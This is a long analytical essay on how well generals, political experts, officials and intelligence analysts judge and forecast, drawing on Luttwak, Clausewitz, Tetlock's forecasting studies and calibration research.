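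The same logic applies to methods that have worked before. In a talk on the book, Luttwak (2002) argued that a company with a good product can usually do more of the same, but a general who keeps repeating a winning formula will eventually be defeated, because each victory provokes a reaction. Neutral states become alarmed, and beaten enemies find allies. Luttwak applied this to tactics too. If somebody invented an antitank weapon that nothing could stop, armies would give up tanks and the weapon would have no targets.

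Recognition depends on a cue meaning the same thing each time it appears. A general who has won three campaigns with fast armoured attacks may have learned a lesson that stopped being true once the enemy studied those campaigns.

But doing the opposite of what seems sensible is not a reliable rule either. Luttwak stresses that trying to surprise the enemy weakens the attacker. A longer route tires the troops and wears out vehicles, and a force that attacks at night can't use all its strength. The attacker is certain to suffer these losses but can only hope to benefit. In ShadowBox Training's *RPD*, a former officer recalls a battalion commander who picked the craziest plan on offer because he thought it would surprise the enemy. The unit did poorly in that day's exercise.

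Steven Postrel, who taught business strategy, reviewed Luttwak's book for Reason in *The Paradoxes of War*. He replied using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. He argued that the two generals may reach an equilibrium, in which neither would change his behaviour even if he learned the other's strategy.

Suppose, for example, that the attack has these chances of success:

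| | Defender guards the good road | Defender guards the bad road |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes the good road | 30% | 90% |
| Attacker takes the bad road | 70% | 10% |

An attacker who always takes the good road will soon find it defended and succeed only 30% of the time. Always taking the bad road is even worse once the defender catches on. But if the attacker picks a road by coin toss, the attack succeeds half the time whichever road the defender guards. The defender can also hold the attacker to 50% by guarding the good road at random two-thirds of the time. The best mix of choices is therefore stable, even though no single choice of road stays good for long.

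A poker player faces the same problem when deciding how often to bluff. This helps explain how Kahneman and Klein could be right about warfare even though opponents adapt. A commander could learn how often to take risks, or learn to spot when a particular enemy has become predictable.

The reply works best for tactics. The right mix depends on the numbers in the table, which come from conditions such as the state of the roads and the range of the guns. These conditions change slowly enough for an army to learn them. The enemy also needs time to notice a pattern and respond, so a method may keep working for a whole battle or longer. In grand strategy, a new ally or weapon can change all the numbers at once, and leaders may not even know which options the other side is considering.

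Klein accepted that officers who rely on recognition and take the first workable option may miss the best one. This matters most when they need to anticipate an opponent's strategy and prepare for the worst case. The first option to come to mind may also be the one the opponent expects. Klein recommended slower analysis when officers need the best answer and have time to look for it.

### Campaigns and grand strategy

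As Clausewitz noted, an attack takes a few moments, a battle a day and a campaign a year. Officers therefore get far fewer chances to practise as they rise. Some cues remain reliable in a campaign. An army needs roughly as much food and fuel this month as last month, and its speed is predictable. Staff officers can calculate these things without intuition, but they need it to judge what the enemy intends, which is much less stable.

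Feedback also gets worse. A campaign may fail because of a bad plan, a stronger enemy, or the ordinary errors, delays and breakdowns that Luttwak calls organisational risk. A commander who loses may have no way to tell which was decisive.

Skill at a lower level of war doesn't necessarily carry over to a higher one. Luttwak's book gives an example from the Cold War, when some people proposed defending Western Europe with large numbers of infantry carrying cheap guided missiles. One against one, such a missile looks far better than an expensive tank. In a real battle, terrain, bad weather and artillery make the missile teams less effective. In a campaign, the attacker can concentrate tanks on a narrow part of the front and overwhelm the teams there, while most other teams are too far away to help. An officer who had seen the missile work on a firing range would have excellent evidence about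 the weapon, but would be wrong to conclude from it that the defence would work.

Clausewitz had likewise seen some men who showed great resolution in junior posts lose it after promotion, because everything around them was new and they understood the danger of a wrong decision. Others brought a reputation from a lower rank that they did not deserve in the new one. He added that if such men saw little action, their weaknesses might never come to light. Both groups are examples of what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, and officers who saw little action got too little feedback to expose it.

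In grand strategy, even the people who made a decision may not learn for years whether it was right. The United States stopped the 1991 Gulf War with Saddam Hussein still in power. Luttwak, who was then selecting bombing targets at the Pentagon, recalled that everyone there had a chance to object and nobody did, because they sensed it was the moment to stop. Eleven years later, an audience member raised the common criticism that America had stopped too soon. By then, Luttwak himself was arguing that leaving Saddam in place was also dangerous.

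Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, is even harder to learn from. If no attack comes, no one can tell from the outside whether the threat worked or the other side never planned to attack. Leaders who build up their forces and then see 20 years of peace will naturally conclude that the build-up kept the peace, but they would have seen the same peace if the build-up had been unnecessary.

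So in grand strategy, the lack of practice and feedback is much clearer than the lack of valid cues. Even if long-term political forecasts are unreliable, a leader might still be able to predict how a rival will respond to an ultimatum next week. There may be valid cues that no leader has seen often enough to learn.

### Elections and diplomacy

Election campaigning gives professionals better practice than grand strategy does. A campaign can show two versions of an advertisement to random groups of voters and find out within days which one they prefer. Staff who do this often could develop good intuitions about wording and images. They could learn much less about the overall plan, because the campaign gets only one result, which also depends on the economy, the candidates and events the staff can't control. A winning team may credit its slogan when voters simply wanted a change of government.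 Its rivals may then copy the slogan, and voters may be tired of it by the next election.

Diplomats also get plenty of practice at some parts of their work. They attend many meetings, often with the same people, and may learn to tell a real objection from a tactical one. But like Hogarth's hiring manager, they see the result of only the choice they made. If the other side accepts an offer, they rarely find out whether it would have accepted less, and if it walks out, they can't be sure that a better offer would have kept it there. The other side also has good reason to hide what it would have accepted, even years later. A diplomat can therefore become a good judge of the people at the table but remain a poor judge of whether the agreement will last.

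### How many battles reveal a good general?

Clausewitz acknowledged that a mediocre mind might hit on the right answer by accident, but he thought the average result would reveal military genius. We can calculate how many results that average would need.

Suppose that one commander wins 60% of battles between evenly matched armies, and another has no special skill and wins 50%. We want a test that an unskilled commander has only a 5% chance of passing, and that the better commander has an 80% chance of passing. The standard approximation for the number of independent battles is

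$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.842\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2\approx152$$

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% limit and 0.842 from the 80% requirement. The square roots measure how much luck affects each commander's results, and the bottom of the fraction is the difference in skill. To pass the test, a commander would have to win at least 86 of 150 battles. An unskilled commander would do that about 4% of the time, and the better one about 77% of the time.

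A chess player who plays six games a day reaches 150 games in less than a month, and a poker player can also get that many trials within weeks. No general fights 150 evenly matched battles in a lifetime. A political consultant who worked on ten close races in every two-year election cycle would need 30 years to reach 150 races.

With only ten battles, a commander would have to win at least nine to pass the test. The better commander would do so less than 5% of the time, and so would almost always fail the test despite being more skilled. If 100 unskilled commanders each fought ten even battles, we should also expect about one of them to pass by luck.

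Exceptional skill takes fewer battles to detect. A commander who wins 80% of evenly matched battles needs only about 15 to pass the same test with the same reliability. A few generals may have been that good and fought that often. But real battles are rarely evenly matched, and one victory can make the next easier by weakening the enemy, so 15 victories in war are weaker evidence of skill than 15 wins at chess.

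The calculation also assumes that we know only who won, but commanders can learn faster if they can see why. A company commander may notice within minutes that the machine guns opened fire too late, and can correct that in the next exercise. A head of government who loses a five-year war has made hundreds of decisions, and the defeat alone doesn't show which were mistakes.

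## How well do experts predict political events?

Commanders fight too few battles for their records to show much about their skill, but a political expert can answer a hundred questions about the future in a few days. Philip Tetlock, whose findings Kahneman and Klein relied on, collected such forecasts from 1984 to 2003 and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007). *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) adds that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, or economic growth being below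 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The experts gave each outcome a probability, and the three had to add up to 100%. Some questions fell within the expert's own field and others outside it.

Accounts of the study give two different totals, 82,361 forecasts and about 28,000. The larger is probably the number of probabilities the experts gave, and the smaller the number of questions they answered. At three probabilities per question, 82,361 would come to about 27,450 questions answered, or roughly 97 per expert. The match is not exact, since *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) puts the number of predictions at about 29,000.

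### Four comparisons

The best-known summary of the results, repeated in the Maclean's article *Superforecasting offers a vigorous argument for common sense*, is that the experts were no more accurate than a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Tetlock himself rejects this summary, and he, Karvetski and colleagues say outright in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) that the study did not show it. The "chimp" is a rule that gives each of the three outcomes an equal chance. Collins writes that the experts only barely beat this rule, while Tschoegl and Armstrong write that the forecasters frequently did worse.

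Overconfident experts can score worse than someone who gives every outcome the same probability, even when they know more than chance. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the one an expert favours happens 55% of the time, when luck would give 33%. If the expert always puts 80% on the favourite and 10% on each of the others, the average squared gap between probability and outcome is 0.230. Giving every outcome a third scores 0.222, which is slightly better because lower scores are more accurate. Tetlock's experts were overconfident. About 15% of the events to which they gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of their sure things did not, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner.

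Collins also reports an objection by the economist Bryan Caplan that Tetlock helped the equal-odds rule by offering only plausible outcomes. If one option had been economic growth of a million per cent, the rule would have given it the same chance as the others, and the experts would have looked much better by comparison.

The experts did far better than the Berkeley undergraduates Tetlock gave the questions to. Collins calls the students' performance "truly woeful". Popular accounts rarely mention this comparison, even though it is the study's closest thing to a test of experts against ordinary people.

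Specialising, however, helped very little. Experts answering questions in their own field struggled to beat experts from other fields on the same questions. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, reports that specialists overestimated the chance of rare events even more than the outsiders did. So a scholar of the Soviet Union might know far more about it than a scholar of Latin America, and feel surer, without being noticeably better at predicting what would happen there.

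The best statistical models beat everyone. Some models were very simple, such as a rule that the recent trend will continue. LeCompte says the average forecaster beat or matched a few of the crudest rules, while Collins says the experts lost to simple extrapolation. Both say the experts lost by a wide margin to more elaborate equations, which predicted a quantity such as growth from its own past values and those of related quantities. One reason the experts lost is that they expected too much change. Governments and policies usually last a little longer, so a rule that assumes they will is right more often than someone who predicts a crisis every year.

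The results suggest that a general political education helps a lot and that further specialised knowledge helps hardly at all. The people the specialists failed to beat were mostly other highly educated professionals, who may have known the subject only from newspapers but were used to thinking about politics. The undergraduates, the least trained group in the study, did much worse. Kahneman and Klein's summary, that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, is therefore too harsh.

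Collins partly defends the experts by pointing out that they were filling in a survey with no serious stakes, and probably gave many of their answers without much thought. The study is therefore a reasonable test of quick expert judgement, but a weaker test of what the same people could do with a week to work on one question. But this defence doesn't explain why the experts did so little better on questions in their own fields, where good answers should have come to them most easily.

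### Foxes and hedgehogs

The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their years of experience or their politics. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox", labels he borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin took them from a line of Greek poetry, which says that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain as much as they can with one favourite theory. Foxes combine ideas from several sources, doubt grand theories and are readier to admit mistakes.

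Foxes did better than hedgehogs in calibration and discrimination, over both short and long periods. LeCompte reports that the worst long-range forecasts came from hedgehogs working in their own speciality. Knowing more apparently gives a hedgehog more material for defending their theory.

Tetlock also measured how far the experts changed their minds. He asked them in advance how likely an event would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. From these answers, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the amount of confidence they should lose if they turn out to be wrong. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and an event happens that had a 20% chance if the theory was true and a 60% chance if the rival theory was. The expert's confidence should drop to 57%. Foxes who were wrong changed their confidence on average by 59% of the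 amount the theorem prescribed, which in this example would leave them at about 66%. Hedgehogs changed theirs by 19% and would still be about 76% sure. When events proved them right, hedgehogs made 80% of the prescribed change, far more than when they were wrong, while foxes made 60%, about the same as before.

The difference in accuracy between foxes and hedgehogs was still smaller than the gap between people and statistical models. Even the most foxlike experts were much less accurate than the models. Hedgehogs erred in opposite directions, so averaging their forecasts offset some of their errors. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes', and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs.

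Open-mindedness can also make forecasts worse. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them give probabilities to many detailed scenarios in which it did or didn't, involving various election results, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they came to 158% on average and 209% among foxes, who could find something plausible in almost every story. When the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 100%, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'.

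### A tournament with feedback

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament in which five university teams competed over four years. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions were generally about events between a month and a year away, and the agency picked ones for which a reasonable probability estimate would be between 10% and 90%. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won.

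*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events by 743 of the project's volunteers. The project had recruited them through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. They all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they did well on intelligence tests. Questions included whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012, and whether a rating agency would downgrade Greece's debt within two months. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and the volunteers could change their forecasts as often as they liked.

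The volunteers' mean Brier score was 0.30 on the scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.53 for giving every outcome the same chance. On the scale from 0 to 1, these scores are about 0.15 and 0.27. On an average day, 75% of a volunteer's forecasts were on the right side of 50%, compared with 47% for guessing.

The tournament doesn't show that the volunteers were much better than the experts in Tetlock's earlier study. Most of the volunteers' questions covered a few months, while Tetlock's covered up to five years, and different people chose the two sets. Volunteers could also skip questions they knew nothing about. Comparisons within the tournament are more informative because the forecasters faced the same questions.

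Those comparisons show that accuracy was not just luck. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions closed, then tracked both groups through the other 174. The groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for two years, whereas they would soon have become indistinguishable if early success had been only luck.

The project assigned people to training and teams at random, so its results also show what caused some of the improvement. The training was a short course on probability that taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as wishful thinking. Team members shared articles online and criticised each other's reasoning. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.17 with training and 0.30 with working in a team. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the average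 trained forecaster was about a third of a standard deviation better than the average untrained one, and the average team member was about 0.6 standard deviations better than the average person working alone. Part of the team effect must come from weak forecasters adopting the opinions of stronger ones among their 14 colleagues.

At the end of the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improves accuracy by 8–12% and that selecting superforecasters improves it by 25–40%. The larger figure includes any benefit from having other superforecasters as teammates, as well as talent. The project left superforecasters out of its main analysis because their experience had been so different from other forecasters'.

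Personal qualities predicted accuracy only weakly. Intelligence and political knowledge each had a correlation of about 0.22 with accuracy, and scores on a test of open-mindedness had a correlation of 0.10. Whether people described themselves as foxes or hedgehogs did not predict accuracy, though a single self-description question is a crude measure of thinking style. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a pattern-recognition test fell from 0.22 over the first 50 questions to 0.10 over the last 50. This could be because practice gradually made up for differences in ability.

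Practice could have this effect because the tournament gave forecasters much of what Kahneman and Klein say experts need. Forecasters answered 121 questions on average. Every question had a definite answer, and the project recalculated their scores each time one closed. Political commentators usually get no such feedback, because predictions like "growing instability" are too vague to score.

But the volunteers used deliberate analysis rather than intuition in Kahneman and Klein's sense. Those who spent longer on a question and updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, and the best of them looked up past frequencies and followed the news closely. The results are therefore more informative about patient analysis than about the quick judgements of an experienced politician. They do show that forecasting political events several months ahead involves skill that can be learned, and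 that most people, including clever and interested ones, had not fully learned it.

### Twenty-five years ahead

The tournament could not test Kahneman and Klein's pessimism about long-range forecasts. Older predictions are rarely a good test either, because their wording is often too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* discusses this problem and collects some examples. One of the clearer ones is a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, when the true number was about 6.1 billion. Population is relatively easy to forecast, though, because most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born.

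In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters a few long-range questions, and by 2022 he could score the answers. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through secession or a dispute between states. He and his colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, because they did not expect anyone to predict, for example, who would be the American president in 25 years.

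Their Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 1, are below. The "usual rate" is a rule that gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries where the event happened. No forecaster could have known that share at the time, so the rule has an unfair advantage.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
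| Nuclear weapons: usual rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: usual rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

All the scores get worse with time, partly because more countries had changed after 25 years than after five, which makes the questions harder for everybody. Comparing the scores with those of the usual-rate rule allows for that. On borders, forecasters' scores were about a third better than the rule's at five years but only about an eighth better at 25. The nuclear specialists' scores were two-thirds better than the rule's at ten years and still one-half better at 25.

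In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) used a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on how common the events are. Given one country where an event happened and one where it didn't, the measure is the chance that forecasters gave the higher probability to the first. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Between five-year and 25-year forecasts, nuclear specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, and generalists' from 0.93 to 0.89. Forecasters' scores on borders fell considerably, from 0.86 to 0.75, but were still well above chance at 25 years.

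When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists, so the specialists had not succeeded by giving every country a high probability. The generalists gave higher probabilities to countries such as Saudi Arabia, Japan and South Korea, which could have built a bomb but had reasons not to.

Tetlock and colleagues adopt the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation for why specialist knowledge would help predict nuclear proliferation but not border changes. Expertise should help most where events follow regular causes that outsiders have not noticed. Building a nuclear bomb requires certain technology and a government that wants the bomb despite sanctions and threats, and a specialist can check whether a country has both. Borders change for many different reasons, so an expert on Sudan knows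 little that would help predict border changes in Kosovo. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, nuclear proliferation has more valid cues than border changes do.

There is also a common mistake in long-range forecasting that has nothing to do with politics. If an event has probability *f* in one period, and the risk stays the same and is independent from one period to the next, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

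$$P = 1-(1-f)^T$$

A 10% risk over five years therefore becomes 41% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates by too little. The nuclear specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

### When change speeds up

Expecting the world to stay roughly as it is works well until something changes quickly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast dangers to humanity and shorter-term developments. Its 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored their forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers.

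The forecasters had badly underestimated progress in AI. The institute's own summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result achieved by AI | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
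| Score on MMLU, an exam across many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But they were far from independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all four, so it is fairer to count the forecasts as one large mistake than as four separate ones. The forecasters also expected cheaper green hydrogen, and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air, than the world had by 2024, so they were not simply wary of new technology.

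Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters could not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow developments, on which such rules are hard to beat, so a forecaster could do worse than the rules overall and still be more useful on the few questions where something did change. On AI, most superforecasters were not more useful even on those questions.

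Tetlock and colleagues see a similar danger in their long-range results. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, and the generalists gave it 13%. No such war happened, so the specialists scored better, but one nuclear attack would have reversed the ranking. As long as an event doesn't happen, a complacent forecaster can have the same excellent record as one who was right to call it unlikely.

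### Is long-term political forecasting impossible?

Kahneman and Klein thought that Tetlock's experts had failed because long-term political forecasting was "simply impossible". But some things about politics may be predictable decades ahead, even if nobody in 1900 could have foretold the course of the century. A forecaster may have no idea who will be governing Sweden in 25 years but be quite sure that the country won't have nuclear weapons.

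The experts' failure is also weaker evidence that political events are unpredictable than Kahneman and Klein took it to be. Statistical equations answered the same questions considerably better, so some of what the experts missed was predictable, though it is less clear how much. An equation that mostly projects existing conditions forward can beat an expert who predicts change too often, even if it gives no indication of when change is coming. Some of the equations' lead must have come from this, and only the rest shows that the data contained warnings the experts had overlooked.

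The best evidence that prediction is possible comes from the nuclear specialists, but it is limited, because only 15 of them took part across the two years. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases of proliferation, with false alarms for only 4% of the other forecasts. But Pakistan was the only country in either survey that went nuclear within the next five years. India also tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but the 1997 survey had not asked about it. The 82% therefore means that nine of eleven specialists were right about one country.

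Over 25 years, three of the 23 candidates became nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The specialists gave each of them a probability above 70% on average, more than they gave any other country. A random pick of three candidates would get all three right once in 1,771 tries, but any attentive observer could have ruled out most of the 23. The specialists themselves took only five seriously, these three plus Iran and Iraq, and a random pick of three from those five would be right one time in ten. The generalists also rated the three future nuclear powers above Iran and Iraq, but by much smaller margins. Iran, which the specialists gave a 52% chance, came so close that it could easily have become a nuclear power too.

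So the specialists may have been somewhat lucky, and Tetlock and colleagues admit that they asked easy questions in a calm period. Even so, "impossible" is too strong. Forecasters did clearly better than chance over 25 years on both subjects, including borders, where specialists had no advantage. The claim is more plausible for particular leaders, wars and revolutions, where small accidents can decide the outcome and no study has found much foresight beyond a few years. A strategist often has to bet on such events but can sometimes wait until they are closer, and people have shown that they can get better at forecasting the next three months.

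## How accurate are officers, officials and intelligence analysts?

The volunteers in the forecasting tournament had no access to state secrets and nothing at stake except their scores. People who work for governments might do better, because they know more and their mistakes have consequences, or worse, because they have less time and must please a boss. The evidence seems contradictory. In a survey of officials from NATO countries and their partners, most would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. Canadian intelligence analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of their forecasts. Experts who tried to predict what the parties to a conflict would decide did barely better than chance.

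### A survey of 1,894 officials

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 people attending four military colleges in North America and Europe between 2015 and 2023. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers, many at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each person judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, which produced 63,130 judgements in all. They judged, for example, whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

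Statements that the officials called 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they called 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed to be completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%.

The officials still had useful knowledge, since the statements they thought likely were true much more often than those they thought unlikely. But their overconfidence cancelled out what this knowledge added to their scores, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every judgement.

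Careers in national security had apparently not taught these officials how far to trust their own judgment. Friedman compared them with 775 members of the public who had taken the same survey as one of the classes. In both groups, statements rated 80% likely were true 55% of the time. The officials may well have known more than the public, but they were just as overconfident at that level. A likely reason is that nobody had ever shown them how accurate their judgments were. Every class said this kind of feedback was new to them.

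The officials also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked half of one group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, the total averaged 110% and exceeded 100% for 244 of them. This bias could matter a great deal when a government asks its analysts about a single danger. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests they might have done better if they had compared several explanations from the start.

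Participants did better when they were warned about overconfidence before the survey. A random selection spent about two minutes reading that earlier classes had been overconfident, and their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. Nearly all the improvement came from greater caution. On average, those who read the warning were 73% sure of whichever answer they favoured, while the others were 78% sure. Even with the warning, participants scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question.

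Only about 4% of the judgements were forecasts. The rest concerned facts that the officials weren't allowed to look up. The officials were even more overconfident on the forecasts, although those questions may have been harder. The survey is good evidence about the first impressions officials might offer in a meeting, but it doesn't show what they would conclude after a day studying the files, or whether they could choose a good plan.

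### Canadian intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies have also rarely measured the accuracy of their considered forecasts. Abbot Smith, who wrote *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* for CIA staff, recalled that when he lectured to trainees, someone always asked how accurate the estimates had been. He admitted his answer was usually vague and unconvincing.

Mandel and Barnes were able to score 1,514 forecasts that one office made from 2005 to 2011. Fifteen analysts there wrote reports on the Middle East and Africa for senior members of the Canadian government. In the internal drafts, they gave each clear forecast a number from 0 to 10. For example, one draft gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the office then checked what had happened.

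The analysts also had an average Brier score of 0.074. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (the discrimination term in the Brier formula, 0.182, divided by the variance term, 0.240), compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. Experience helped too. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, senior analysts gave the higher probability to the one that happened about 95% of the time, and junior analysts about 91%.

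The analysts were also underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found that treating a stated chance of 7.5 out of 10 as 9 out of 10, and 9 as 10, made the forecasts much better calibrated. The analysts were most underconfident on questions that were difficult or especially important to policy.

These impressive figures don't show how much insight the forecasts required. A hypothetical analyst might forecast only whether governments will survive the year, in a region where 95% of them do. The analyst knows nothing about any particular government and always gives survival a 90% chance, but words 60% of the forecasts as "the government will survive" (90% likely) and the other 40% as "the government will fall" (10% likely). The results would closely resemble the Canadian ones, with 95% of forecasts on the right side of 50%, about 80% of the variation in outcomes explained, and slight underconfidence.

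The real analysts covered far more varied subjects, and they still did well on the forecasts that experts classed as harder. But Mandel and Barnes didn't test how a rule that always predicts no change would do on the same questions, and such simple rules are hard to beat in politics. So we can't tell how much of the analysts' success came from knowing that most things stay the same.

The score also leaves out about a third of the clear forecasts. Some used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert into a probability. Others were worded so loosely that nobody could say for certain whether they had come true. When Mandel and Barnes counted the first kind as 50% forecasts, the score worsened only to 0.097. Counting doubtful outcomes as partly true or partly false gave 0.090. Leaving out these forecasts therefore does not explain the good score, but their vagueness did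 make them less useful.

Mandel and Barnes repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). They took 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and tried to translate phrases such as "likely" into numbers. They could do this for only 2,013, because the other 44% were too imprecise. The forecasts they could score were again accurate and underconfident. Mandel and Barnes also looked for signs that the analysts did well only because their subjects were easy. Forecasts that the reports highlighted as key judgements were as good as the others, and near-certain forecasts did not separate events from non-events as well as less certain ones did. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because key judgements may also mostly predict that things will continue as they are.

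Analysts' job is to advise, so even a perfect record would show only that leaders had good information. Such information is still an important part of strategy, because a government that knows which neighbours are likely to attack in the next six months can put its troops in the right place.

### American intelligence reports

American intelligence reports did much worse in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), which tested 99 forecasts from 41 reports. Each report gave the agreed view of analysts from several agencies. The forecasts were in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they implied. Of 24 events with an implied probability of about 70%, only eight happened. Of 29 with an implied probability of about 30%, one happened. An internal prediction market, in which intelligence staff bet points on the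 same questions, was more accurate.

Some of these failures may come from how Stastny and Lehner turned the reports into questions. In their fictional example, a report warns that a confrontation between two groups could lead to "widespread fighting". The matching question is whether a clash will kill at least 100 people within one week, before a certain date. Serious fighting could break out and the answer could still be no. If the real questions were often narrower than the warnings behind them, the reports would seem to predict too much trouble.

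The readers' interpretations of the reports may also have been a problem. In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) pointed out that the readers gave their own forecasts just before estimating what each report implied, and that the two numbers were strongly related. Their own forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, about as good as the market's 0.188, while their interpretations of the reports scored worse, at 0.252. Mandel concluded that the study can't show whether the reports or the interpretations were at fault.

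This may not make much difference to a minister who has to act on a report. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the highest and lowest interpretations were at least 50 percentage points apart. Two experienced readers might disagree about whether the same report predicted war or peace.

There is also some evidence that an intelligence service can learn. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments, made from 1957 to 1966, of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of those Miller could test were correct, but the early ones were highly inaccurate and the later ones highly accurate. Miller attributes the improvement to lessons from the early failures. This was a good subject to learn from because similar questions came up repeatedly. The record over a longer period is less encouraging. *Predicting Proliferation*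 (Yusuf 2009) reviewed forecasts since the start of the Cold War and found that most overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. Intelligence services made this mistake less than independent experts did.

### Predicting what the other side will do

Above all, a strategist needs to forecast what an opponent will decide. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested how well people can do this, using eight real conflicts. Participants read a short description of each conflict up to the point where the parties had to decide, then tried to pick the real decision from a list of three to six. The conflicts were obscure, or had false names, so that participants would not recognise them.

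Only one of the eight conflicts was between governments. By 1975, Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries had massed troops on the border when Saudi Arabia called them to talks. Participants had to predict whether Iraq would go to war, bomb the dam, or get more water from Syria without fighting. The other conflicts included a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover and a campaign by Dutch artists for public money.

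The experts specialised in conflict, forecasting or the type of dispute at issue. They were right 32% of the time, compared with 29% for university students and 28% for picking at random. Experts with at least five years' experience in managing conflicts did slightly worse than those with less, at 29% against 36%. Green and Armstrong had described the task beforehand to audiences, who expected experts to be right 45% of the time.

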